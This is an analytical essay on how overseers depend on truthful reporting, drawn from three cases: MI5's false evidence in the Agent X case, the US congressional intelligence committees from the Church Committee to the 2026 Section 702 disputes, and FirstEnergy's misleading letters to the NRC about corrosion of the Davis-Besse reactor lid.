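In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court in London to stop the BBC from identifying a man known as X, a violent neo-Nazi and an informant for MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The BBC reporter Daniel De Simone had found that X had abused two former partners and had tried to terrorise one of them, known as Beth, by telling her he worked for MI5. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is an informant. A senior officer, Witness A, gave evidence that MI5 had kept to this policy throughout its dealings with De Simone. This was false, because an MI5 officer had told De Simone that X was an informant.

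The BBC's special advocates asked about this evidence. According to the High Court, MI5 affirmed it and added more detail. The judge then granted an injunction that let the BBC report the allegations but not identify X. He drafted his public rulings to avoid revealing whether X was an informant.

The special advocates asked the right question, but MI5 gave them a false answer. De Simone knew what MI5 had told him, but special advocates cannot ask their client's side whether secret evidence is true. Their question also did some harm, because the false answer went on to affect a review by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the agencies' use of covert powers and was examining how MI5 had handled X. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, an early draft of IPCO's report contradicted the evidence given to the court, but IPCO rewrote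 it after MI5 supplied false information. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) explains that MI5 had relied on the wrong answers it had already given the special advocates and the court.

Evidence that MI5 did not control exposed the falsehood. The BBC had its own recordings of the reporter's dealings with MI5, and they contradicted Witness A. In early 2025, three years after the statement, the government conceded that it was false. An internal MI5 investigation and an outside review by Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service, both blamed a series of mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead the court.

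The judges did not take the reviews on trust. The government resisted handing over secret material, then gave the judges the full version of Jones's review, and the court ordered it to produce the internal report and notes of interviews with officers. In July 2025 the judges found the explanations deficient. They wrote that they had the impression that the truth had to be "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5", according to the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*. The High Court's *Attorney General v BBC and Beth v Investigatory Powers Tribunal press summary* (2025) lists those misled as the special advocates, the High Court, the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies, and the commissioner, and adds that each safeguard depends on "high standards of candour".

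In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a new investigation under the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson. Sir John Goldring, a deputy commissioner, led it, and Leveson published the report in July 2026. Goldring found that the officer who broke the policy had known throughout what he had done and never reported it. Others in MI5 also knew. MI5's own file on X contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry, so a sceptical reader with access to it might have caught the problem without any recording. MI5's lawyers had also assumed that officers understood their duty of candour and had not explained it to them. According to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ responds to inspectorate's findings that MI5 'lied' to courts*, Goldring concluded that at least one senior officer had lied knowingly and repeatedly over several years, which is hard to reconcile with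 the earlier finding of honest mistakes.

MI5 has apologised, and earlier in 2026 it paid compensation to settle Beth's claim. On 3 November 2026 the High Court ruled that bringing contempt proceedings against any officer, the director general or MI5 itself would not be in the public interest, as The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports. The judges left the police free to pass evidence of other offences, such as perverting the course of justice, to prosecutors. So far the known consequences of the false evidence are embarrassment, a settlement and a programme of internal reform, which may do little to deter other officers from misreporting awkward facts.

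### The British bill on candour

While the Agent X case was under way, Parliament was debating a broader remedy. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would legally require officials to tell the truth about public disasters, even when it damages them. People call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football fans. It took until 2012 for an independent inquiry to establish that police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

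The bill stalled over whether it should apply to the intelligence services. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reports that the government gave way to bereaved families and agreed to include the services, with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security. The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July, two days before Goldring's report came out. In October it was still at committee stage in the House of Lords.

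The duty alone would probably not have prevented the false evidence about X, because MI5's officers already had a duty of candour to the courts and Goldring found that they had breached it. Including the agencies still matters because outsiders have the least chance of checking their accounts. The effect will depend on who runs the secure process and whether they can see an agency's files or only what the agency decides to send them.

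## Congress's intelligence committees since the Church Committee

Unlike a court, Congress does not have to wait for an agency to bring it a case. It funds the intelligence agencies, can subpoena their documents and officials, and can hire its own investigators. For almost thirty years after it created the CIA in 1947, it hardly used these powers. Subcommittees of the armed services committees were nominally in charge, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. Some members preferred this arrangement. In 1956, when the Senate voted down a proposed joint oversight committee, Senator Leverett Saltonstall said that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that he was reluctant to seek information he "would rather not have".

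### How the Church Committee got the files

After press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, the Senate voted 82 to 4 in January 1975 to set up an investigating committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Earlier committees could also have issued subpoenas, but Church had more than a hundred staff working full time on one subject. He also had some help from the CIA's director, William Colby, who believed the agency would survive only if it cooperated.

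Two years earlier, Colby's predecessor had ordered CIA staff to report anything the agency had done that might have broken its charter. Their answers filled almost 700 pages, which people in the agency called the "Family Jewels". Colby gave them to the committee, so its staff began with the CIA's own list of its possible offences.

The CIA's list, which the NSA had not written and could not edit, also exposed an NSA secret. L. Britt Snider, a lawyer on the committee's staff, later recalled that it mentioned office space in New York that the CIA had provided so that the NSA could copy telegrams. The NSA at first resisted his questions, but he eventually learned that telegraph companies had been giving it copies of international telegrams since the 1940s.

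By April 1976 the Church Committee had interviewed about 800 witnesses and gone through 110,000 documents. It reported that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters, that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders. But the committee could not read files the CIA had destroyed. In 1973 Richard Helms, then the agency's director, had ordered the destruction of its files on MKULTRA, a programme that tested LSD and other drugs on people, some without their knowledge. In 1977, while answering a freedom of information request, the agency found thousands more pages on the programme among old financial records.

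### The duty to inform

The Church Committee recommended a permanent successor, and the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976. The House followed in 1977. President Carter ordered the agencies in 1978 to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", and Congress put the duty into law in 1980. The duty covers illegal activities, serious failures and significant activities, including those an agency is still planning. Agencies must also supply information that the committees request.

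An agency's duty to inform the committees is broader than the duty of candor in court, because it applies even when the agency is not asking for anything. It is also weaker, because the law sets no penalty for an agency that tells the committees too little, whereas a lawyer who misleads a judge risks professional discipline. Withholding information from Congress is usually not a crime, though lying to it is. Congress can retaliate by cutting a budget or blocking a nominee, but only if its members notice the omission and care enough to act.

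The duty also has exceptions. Agencies may limit what they report out of "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Special rules apply to covert action, meaning operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each operation in a written "finding" and normally report it to the committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. If he tells nobody beforehand, he must inform the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion".

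A 1980 law required presidents who had not given the intelligence committees prior notice of a covert action to inform them "in a timely fashion." In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell the committees, which learned of the sales ten months later from the press. Justice Department lawyers then argued that the law gave him "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell them. Congress rewrote the rules in 1991 but kept the phrase "in a timely fashion." Since 2010 a president who briefs only the eight congressional and committee leaders must give written reasons and tell the other committee members that the restricted briefing took place.

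Administrations have also confined briefings to a few leaders when no covert action was involved. The George W. Bush administration did so for the NSA's warrantless wiretapping after 2001. Alfred Cumming, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in 2006 that limiting the briefings in this way appeared inconsistent with the law.

### What a briefed member can do

Small briefings reduce the risk of a leak, but the few members who attend have little ability to judge what they hear, because they usually cannot bring staff, take notes away, consult an expert or tell their colleagues. After a briefing on the wiretapping programme in July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult either, and therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate,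 much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms.

Without notes, members may later be unable to prove what an agency told them. In 2009 the CIA said it had briefed Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, on four dates in 2002 about its interrogation of terrorism suspects. Graham habitually recorded his days in small notebooks, which showed that three of those briefings had never happened, and the agency conceded the error. Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss, who attended a briefing together in September 2002, disagreed about whether the CIA had said it was already using harsh techniques. The agency's list of briefings supported Goss, but it also contained the errors about Graham.

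A member who knows that an official has misled the public may also be unable to say so. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew about the phone records programme but could not publicly explain why the answer was wrong, and the public learned the truth only when Edward Snowden leaked documents that June. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, as The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026) points out. The Senate can still punish a member for revealing secrets, such as by removing them from the committee. It can also publish classified information over a president's objection, but only by majority vote.

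The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 entitles certain members of Congress and staff to attend "any proceeding" of the FISA court. The Justice Department, whose lawyers are usually the only ones arguing there, then wrote the rules for these observers, so the department being overseen controls how much Congress can see. Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that the rules ban note-taking and forbid observers to share what they hear outside a small designated group. The department also claimed the right to remove observers for part of a hearing and said it could fit in only four at a time. The senators saw no security reason for these limits, since everyone entitled to attend has a security clearance.

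### Police patrols and fire alarms

Secrecy only partly explains why Congress oversees intelligence poorly. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways of supervising an agency. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to spot violations and complain, such as access to records or the right to sue, and then responds to their complaints.

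McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to routinely inspecting agencies ("police patrols"). Members who patrol spend much of that time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and they may find violations that no voter cares about. Alarms leave most of the looking to the people who complain, and a member who fixes their problem can take the credit. Congress may therefore be supervising agencies efficiently even when it seems to neglect them.

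Oversight that relies on outside complaints works only if somebody notices the harm and is free to complain. People whose emails the NSA has copied do not know it. The company that handed over the emails is not allowed to tell the customer, and an employee who goes to the press risks prison. Complaints are therefore rare, and the intelligence committees have to look for problems themselves, which is the kind of oversight that members have least reason to do.

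Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for Church, found that oversight surges after a scandal or a major failure, stays vigorous for a while and then fades. His examples include the revelations of 1974, the Iran arms affair, the unmasking of the Soviet mole Aldrich Ames in 1994 and the attacks of September 2001. In each case the alarm came from outside the committees' routine work.

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, puts more of the blame on Congress itself. Her 2011 article *The Domestic Politics of Irrational Intelligence Oversight* argues that voters seldom reward oversight and few organised interest groups press for it. Members also need years to learn a technical subject that they cannot discuss in public. Congress has made oversight harder by limiting how long members may serve on the House committee and by giving its appropriations committees the final say over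 the agencies' money.

Congress has been slow to change these arrangements. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional" and proposed either a joint committee or intelligence committees that also controlled funding. Congress adopted neither, though the Senate did abolish its intelligence committee's eight-year term limit. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Halchin and Kaiser 2012) lists other panels that reached similarly harsh conclusions in 2010 and 2011.

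The vote on the Iraq war in October 2002 supports Zegart's argument. Members could read a classified 92-page assessment of Iraq's weapons, which included dissents from within the intelligence agencies. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. Giving the other members more information would not have helped. Still, weak incentives and secrecy reinforce each other, because members have less reason to study a secret document if they can't quote it, show it to an expert or tell voters what it contains.

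### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The committees' largest investigation since Church's began after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its interrogations of terrorism suspects. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, assured the Senate committee that written cables described the same interrogations, and let its staff read them. The cables described much harsher treatment than the CIA had reported to the committee, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole interrogation programme.

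The CIA would not send its files to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee's staff worked in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied, and CIA contractors screened each document before releasing it. Over several years the staff received more than six million pages. In 2010 they noticed that documents they had already read were disappearing. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later said that the CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages. The agency also held back more than 9,000 documents while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential.

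The Senate Intelligence Committee finished a 6,700-page study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program in 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The study found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, of whom at least 26 did not meet the government's standard for detention. The committee's staff also checked the 20 examples that the CIA had cited most prominently as evidence that harsh interrogation worked, and concluded that each was wrong in fundamental respects.

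According to the summary, the CIA misinformed the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about how brutal the interrogations were and what they achieved. The agency first briefed the Senate committee's two leaders in September 2002, after it had begun using the techniques. The other members learned of them in September 2006, hours before President Bush disclosed the programme to the public. One appendix compares Hayden's 2007 testimony to the committee with CIA records that contradict it.

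In its written response, the CIA admitted that it had managed the programme badly and that some of its statements had been inaccurate. It denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence, but said it was "unknowable" whether other methods would have produced the same information. The committee's Republicans, most of whom opposed the study's conclusions, objected that the staff had interviewed none of the officials involved.

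The committee's staff did not interview CIA employees because the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation, and the agency would not compel employees to talk to the committee while they might face charges. The staff instead used transcripts of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. The lack of new interviews matters most for the question of intent, because a cable can show that a statement to Congress was false without showing whether the official who made it knew. On whether Congress received accurate information, records from the time are better evidence than officials' later recollections, and the CIA accepted some of the corrections.

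The staff had also found an internal CIA review of the same files, begun under Leon Panetta, Hayden's successor. Feinstein said the review acknowledged significant wrongdoing that the agency's official response disputed. The CIA had not intended to share the review. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained it, and the agency's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to investigate the staff.

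When Feinstein described the search in a Senate speech that March, John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, denied the hacking allegation, saying "nothing could be further from the truth". In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the complaint against its staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. A review board he appointed recommended no punishment, saying the two sides had never agreed on clear rules for the network. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody.

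The Senate Intelligence Committee staff who studied the CIA's detention and interrogation program had probably read more of an intelligence agency's raw records than any congressional investigators before them. But the CIA owned the computers they used, so it could take documents back and see what the staff had found. The full study is still classified.

### The limits on briefings since 2025

In June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight, said he learned about the attack from Twitter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*. Days later, someone leaked a preliminary military intelligence assessment that the damage was less than President Trump had claimed. The administration responded by planning to share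 less classified information with Congress, according to Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress* (2025).

Officials complained that the leak came almost as soon as they put the assessment on CAPNET, a system for sharing secrets with Congress. In Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025), Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson defends the restriction, while Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asks what Trump is "hiding". That week, the House Intelligence Committee (2025) published a letter to the attorney general and the FBI director, whose signers condemned leaks but said they knew of no evidence of who was responsible. People in the executive branch also had the assessment, so the timing is weak evidence that the leak came from Congress.

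Before the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight congressional leaders for an hour. He phoned them the night before the first strikes and reached seven. OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) reports that the armed services committees received notice only after the strikes had begun. The administration had given even less notice before the Venezuela mission, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026).

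Neither attack on Iran was a covert action, so the rule that lets a president tell only eight members of Congress did not strictly apply. In practice, administrations now call those eight about anything sensitive. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, also blamed Congress, telling reporters that it had so far been irrelevant "because we've not used our power", according to NOTUS.

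### The dispute over the March 2026 ruling

In April 2026 the Justice Department gave Congress the FISA court's secret ruling of 17 March, which reportedly faulted the agencies' tools for searching Americans' messages. Section 702 was due to expire on 30 April. The Senate could extend it quickly only if no senator objected, and Wyden did. According to The American Prospect, he wanted the extension to require an early release of the ruling.

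Wyden settled for a letter in which the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and Warner told the attorney general and the director of national intelligence that they "expect" publication within 15 days. Wyden read it aloud, as the Congressional Record's *Amending the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2026) shows, and the Senate extended the law to 12 June. The Intercept reported that Cotton had accused Wyden earlier that day of "distorting highly classified material in public" and warned that there would one day be consequences.

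The letter had no legal force, and the administration let the date pass, according to a statement from Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. With another vote approaching, Wyden (2026) wrote to every senator on 3 June. He could not describe the ruling in that letter, so he put his account in a classified one that colleagues could read at Senate Security, the office that stores the chamber's classified material. He also wrote that one category of FBI searches, which includes those for American politicians, activists and journalists, had more than tripled in 2025, and that the bureau refused to explain why. Without an explanation, Congress can't easily tell whether the rise reflects political targeting, as Wyden fears, or a change in how agents label searches.

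Section 702 expired on 12 June. *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (2026), from Ron Wyden's office, blames Cotton for blocking a five-week extension that would have added some transparency measures. A separate law requires the government to publish significant FISA court rulings within 180 days. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that this deadline passed on 13 September. EPIC is now suing for a document that the intelligence committees have had since April.

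Even members of the Senate intelligence committee disagree about the ruling. Wyden says it found serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights, and Cotton says Wyden distorts secret material. Voters can't check which senator is right, because only other senators can read the ruling, in a secure room.

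## The Davis-Besse reactor and the plant owner's reports to its regulator

Secrecy does little to hamper the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It licenses the country's commercial reactors, stations its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Companies licensed to run nuclear plants (*licensees*) must give the agency complete and accurate information. Yet in late 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running for weeks when corrosion had eaten almost through the steel lid of its reactor. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had misled the agency about its inspections. The NRC had also seen symptoms of a leak for about three years without recognising what they meant.

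### The request for inspections

Davis-Besse's reactor sits in a steel vessel full of water at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit and more than a hundred times normal air pressure. The vessel's lid, or head, is a steel dome more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles pass through it so machinery above can raise and lower the rods that control the nuclear reaction.

In early 2001 the operator of a similar plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around several nozzles. Earlier cracks had mostly run lengthwise, which the NRC considered less urgent. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the nozzle could snap and shoot out of the lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

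In August the NRC sent operators a bulletin, a formal request for information. The agency asked those with the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. They also had to describe their inspections over the past four years and anything that had blocked their view of the bare metal. The operators of all but two of the most vulnerable reactors agreed to meet the deadline.

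FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling anyway. It estimated that a shutdown starting in January would last 45 days instead of 34, and the company would have to pay more for replacement electricity.

### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

FirstEnergy argued its case to its regulator in a series of letters that autumn. It later admitted, in the facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), that the letters contained false statements.

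One of FirstEnergy's false statements to the NRC was about how much of the reactor lid its staff had ever seen. A large cylinder surrounded the nozzles, and the only way to look inside was to push a camera through small openings around its base. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who directed the 1996 inspection, reported at the time that he could see only 50 to 60% of the lid. In October 2001, FirstEnergy told the NRC in a letter that the 1996 inspection had covered the entire lid. Goyal had reviewed and approved the letter.

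FirstEnergy also falsely told the NRC that the cleaning of the lid in spring 2000 would allow a proper inspection of the bare metal in 2002. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge, had technicians loosen the boric acid deposits with hot water and knock off chunks with bars, but they left a considerable amount near the top.

A federal appeals court opinion, attached to an NRC (2010) filing, later described how staff prepared the first letter. Siemaszko's first draft mentioned that the small openings had limited the cleaning, and said that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles. Goyal doubted the figure because so much boric acid had been visible, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". A contractor coordinating the reply asked what that meant, and Siemaszko said 90%. The letter that FirstEnergy sent on 4 September did not describe any limits on access, though the NRC had specifically asked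 about them.

The estimate of the plant's accident risk that FirstEnergy sent the NRC also relied on the false account of the 1996 inspection. It assumed that the inspection had covered every nozzle except four at the centre of the lid, and Goyal assured the person who wrote the estimate that this was right. FirstEnergy left those four out of the calculation because an engineering analysis had indicated that they would not develop the dangerous kind of crack. The nozzles later found to be leaking were near the centre.

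### The compromise and the cavity

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the NRC's decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). It reported that NRC staff concluded in September 2001 that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying, and that in November they drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year.

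Late that month the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials later called the measures "window dressing". Other staff thought the operator mattered, but they learned after the deal that this person would also have other duties.

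FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 and found three leaking nozzles. It discovered the damage to the lid by accident while repairing one of them. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, workers removed their cutting equipment from the nozzle on 6 March and it tipped until it touched its neighbour, although solid steel should have held it in place. The next day, after clearing away boric acid, they found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside the nozzle.

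The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. When the water leaks out, most of it normally flashes to steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals. But under a thick crust of these crystals, some of the water can stay liquid as its acid becomes more concentrated, and this liquid rapidly corrodes carbon steel.

Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, which GAO says was less than a third of an inch thick, still covered the cavity. The lining was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed. In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

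### The rule on information and the penalties

Under 10 CFR 50.9, the information a licensee sends the NRC and the records the agency requires it to keep must be complete and accurate. A licensee must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety. Under 10 CFR 50.5, the NRC can act against individuals who deliberately cause a breach.

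The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) lists both inaccurate and incomplete statements by FirstEnergy. The company inaccurately wrote that the narrow gap above the lid did not impede a proper inspection, although its own reports contradicted this. Its answer was also incomplete because it did not mention the deposits that blocked the view in 1998 and 2000.

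The agency also cited the plant's internal records. On an April 2000 work order, Siemaszko had signed a statement that workers had cleaned the lid "without deviation". An inspector who checked FirstEnergy's letters against that work order would have found that they agreed.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the largest fine in its history. Of this, $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak that its licence prohibited. The false letters and records accounted for only $230,000, because the law capped fines at $110,000 or $120,000 per violation per day. The fine for the leak could have reached about $75 million, but the agency took into account how much the long shutdown had already cost the company. GAO put that cost at about $640 million by March 2004.

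In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecuting it. The company admitted that the department could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). A penalty that only cancels the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects to escape detection some of the time can still expect to profit. The shutdown cost far more than the penalty, but FirstEnergy would have had to replace the lid even if its letters had been truthful.

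Juries also convicted two employees, each on three counts. David Geisen, an engineering manager who worked on the letters and on presentations to the NRC, received four months of home confinement, three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008) reports that Siemaszko's jury convicted him of concealing information but acquitted him on two counts of making false statements. The appeals court upheld both men's convictions in 2010. Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements.

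What Geisen knew remained in dispute. The trial judge told jurors that they could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and the Department of Justice defended that instruction in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010). But the NRC's licensing board, an internal tribunal, set aside the agency's order barring him from nuclear work. The commissioners affirmed the board's decision (NRC, 2010) six weeks after the appeals court upheld his conviction.

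### What the NRC could see for itself

GAO did not examine FirstEnergy's conduct, because criminal investigators were still doing so. It asked why the NRC had not found the corrosion itself.

One symptom was an unexplained loss of cooling water, which was at most about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998. The loss then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons, mostly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the loss settled at between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, several times the old level. The NRC's limit was one gallon a minute, so it did not pursue the matter. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

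Boric acid was also spreading through the building around the reactor. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean its air coolers before 1998, but it cleaned them 28 times between late that year and May 2001. The acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust particles. NRC inspectors noted these problems in 1999 and called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

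A FirstEnergy official said they had shown one of the NRC's two resident inspectors a report in 2000 with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid. The inspector did not remember this but had no reason to doubt it. He told GAO that he would not have considered the deposits significant and would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting. A regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown did not know about the NRC's own warnings on boric acid.

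The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout these years, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Fewer inspections made the agency less likely to find problems, and the lack of findings helped keep the rating high. Understaffing weakened oversight further, since the regional office had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse for about a year and a half between 1997 and 2000.

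### The risk estimate

In deciding whether the reactor could run until February, some NRC officials relied on an estimate of the risk. Staff put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year. They took from FirstEnergy the chance that such a leak would damage the core, which was 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the added risk of core damage:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

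The NRC judged the risk using its guidance on licence changes, under which it generally refused any change that raised the risk by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. GAO therefore concluded that the risk was above the accepted level by the agency's own reckoning.

The NRC objected that this was only an intermediate step, since the reactor was going to run for another seven weeks, not a year. The agency put the added risk for that period at about 1 in 200,000, though scaling the yearly figure to seven weeks gives something closer to 1 in 140,000. Adjusting for the shorter time is reasonable, but the limit should then also be one meant for short periods. GAO points to NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules, which suggests that an added risk above 1 in 2 million, a tenth of the agency's figure, is unacceptable. NRC officials replied that they had temporarily allowed much higher risks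 at other plants.

The estimate's omission of lid corrosion matters more than the dispute over limits. It covered only nozzles that cracked and broke. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, concluded that the true risk was probably unacceptably large. They noted that the French nuclear industry had recognised this kind of corrosion in the previous decade. An internal NRC memo in 1994 also accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but the agency concluded that this would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

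### The NRC's defence

NRC officials told GAO (NRC, 2004) that the agency "must rely heavily on our licensees" for complete and accurate information, and that they assume in every risk assessment that they have it. They had understood that FirstEnergy had made efforts to clean the lid. They said that boric acid does not corrode a clean lid when it leaks onto it, and that the six similar plants with leaking nozzles had found only small amounts of dry crystals. GAO replied that the NRC itself had decided to rely on FirstEnergy's account and could have asked for more information about the lid.

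The agency's inspector general had been harsher in December 2002, concluding that the NRC allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003) rejected this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, writing on behalf of the five-member commission he chaired. He wrote that the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern before 16 February. He also wrote that the cracks found later were within the range the experts had predicted.

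Meserve's defence is sound on the cracks, and GAO did not necessarily fault the NRC's decision, given what the agency knew. But the NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. GAO found no evidence either way on whether money had influenced the decision.

GAO also thought the NRC had demanded too much proof. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence required it to shut down if a nozzle was leaking. According to GAO, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown, which nobody could get without shutting the plant down. Meserve denied that the agency had required absolute proof, and said it would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified waiting. The bulletin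 did put the burden on the operator to inspect or explain, but that requirement loses much of its benefit when the regulator accepts an explanation it cannot check.

### The report for the insurance dispute

In 2007 the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had hired the consultancy Exponent to analyse how the cavity formed. FirstEnergy was in arbitration with its insurer, Nuclear Energy Insurance Limited, at the time of the hiring. Exponent concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy had earlier told the NRC that it formed much more slowly, and the NRC's own inspection team had concluded that the corrosion went undetected for at least four years.

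A fast-growing cavity would presumably have helped the company's insurance claim, because its staff would have had little chance to notice it. It would also have alarmed the operators of other plants, who can examine a reactor's lid only during a shutdown. The insurer wrote to FirstEnergy on 23 February 2007 to raise a safety concern. The same day, FirstEnergy told the NRC's resident inspectors that the report existed, and they passed the news on. According to the NRC, the company handed over the report in March, at the agency's request.

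The NRC soon decided the report contained nothing new. It said the inspections it now required would catch cracks before serious corrosion set in, and that the rapid cracking Exponent described involved a particular batch of metal that was not in the plant's new lid. It still asked FirstEnergy to explain how the two accounts differed. The company's reply in May did not try to reconcile them or explain how a cavity only weeks old could account for the boric acid and rust that had been building up on its equipment.

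FirstEnergy had not used the Exponent report to support any request to the NRC, so the agency had no submission to check for completeness. The duty to volunteer information under 10 CFR 50.9 covers only information that the licensee itself has identified as significant for safety. An insurer with money at stake raised the safety question, and even then the NRC heard about it through FirstEnergy.

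### Candour and expertise

Truthful letters would probably have settled the argument over the shutdown date. The NRC has said it would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the leak. Even admitting that staff had seen little more than half the lid in 1996, and had left heavy deposits on it in 2000, would have badly weakened FirstEnergy's case while a shutdown order was ready. The cavity would already have been there, but the NRC's own task force judged that better information in autumn 2001 might have revealed the damage "a few months sooner", which would have mattered if the lid had only 2 to 13 months left.

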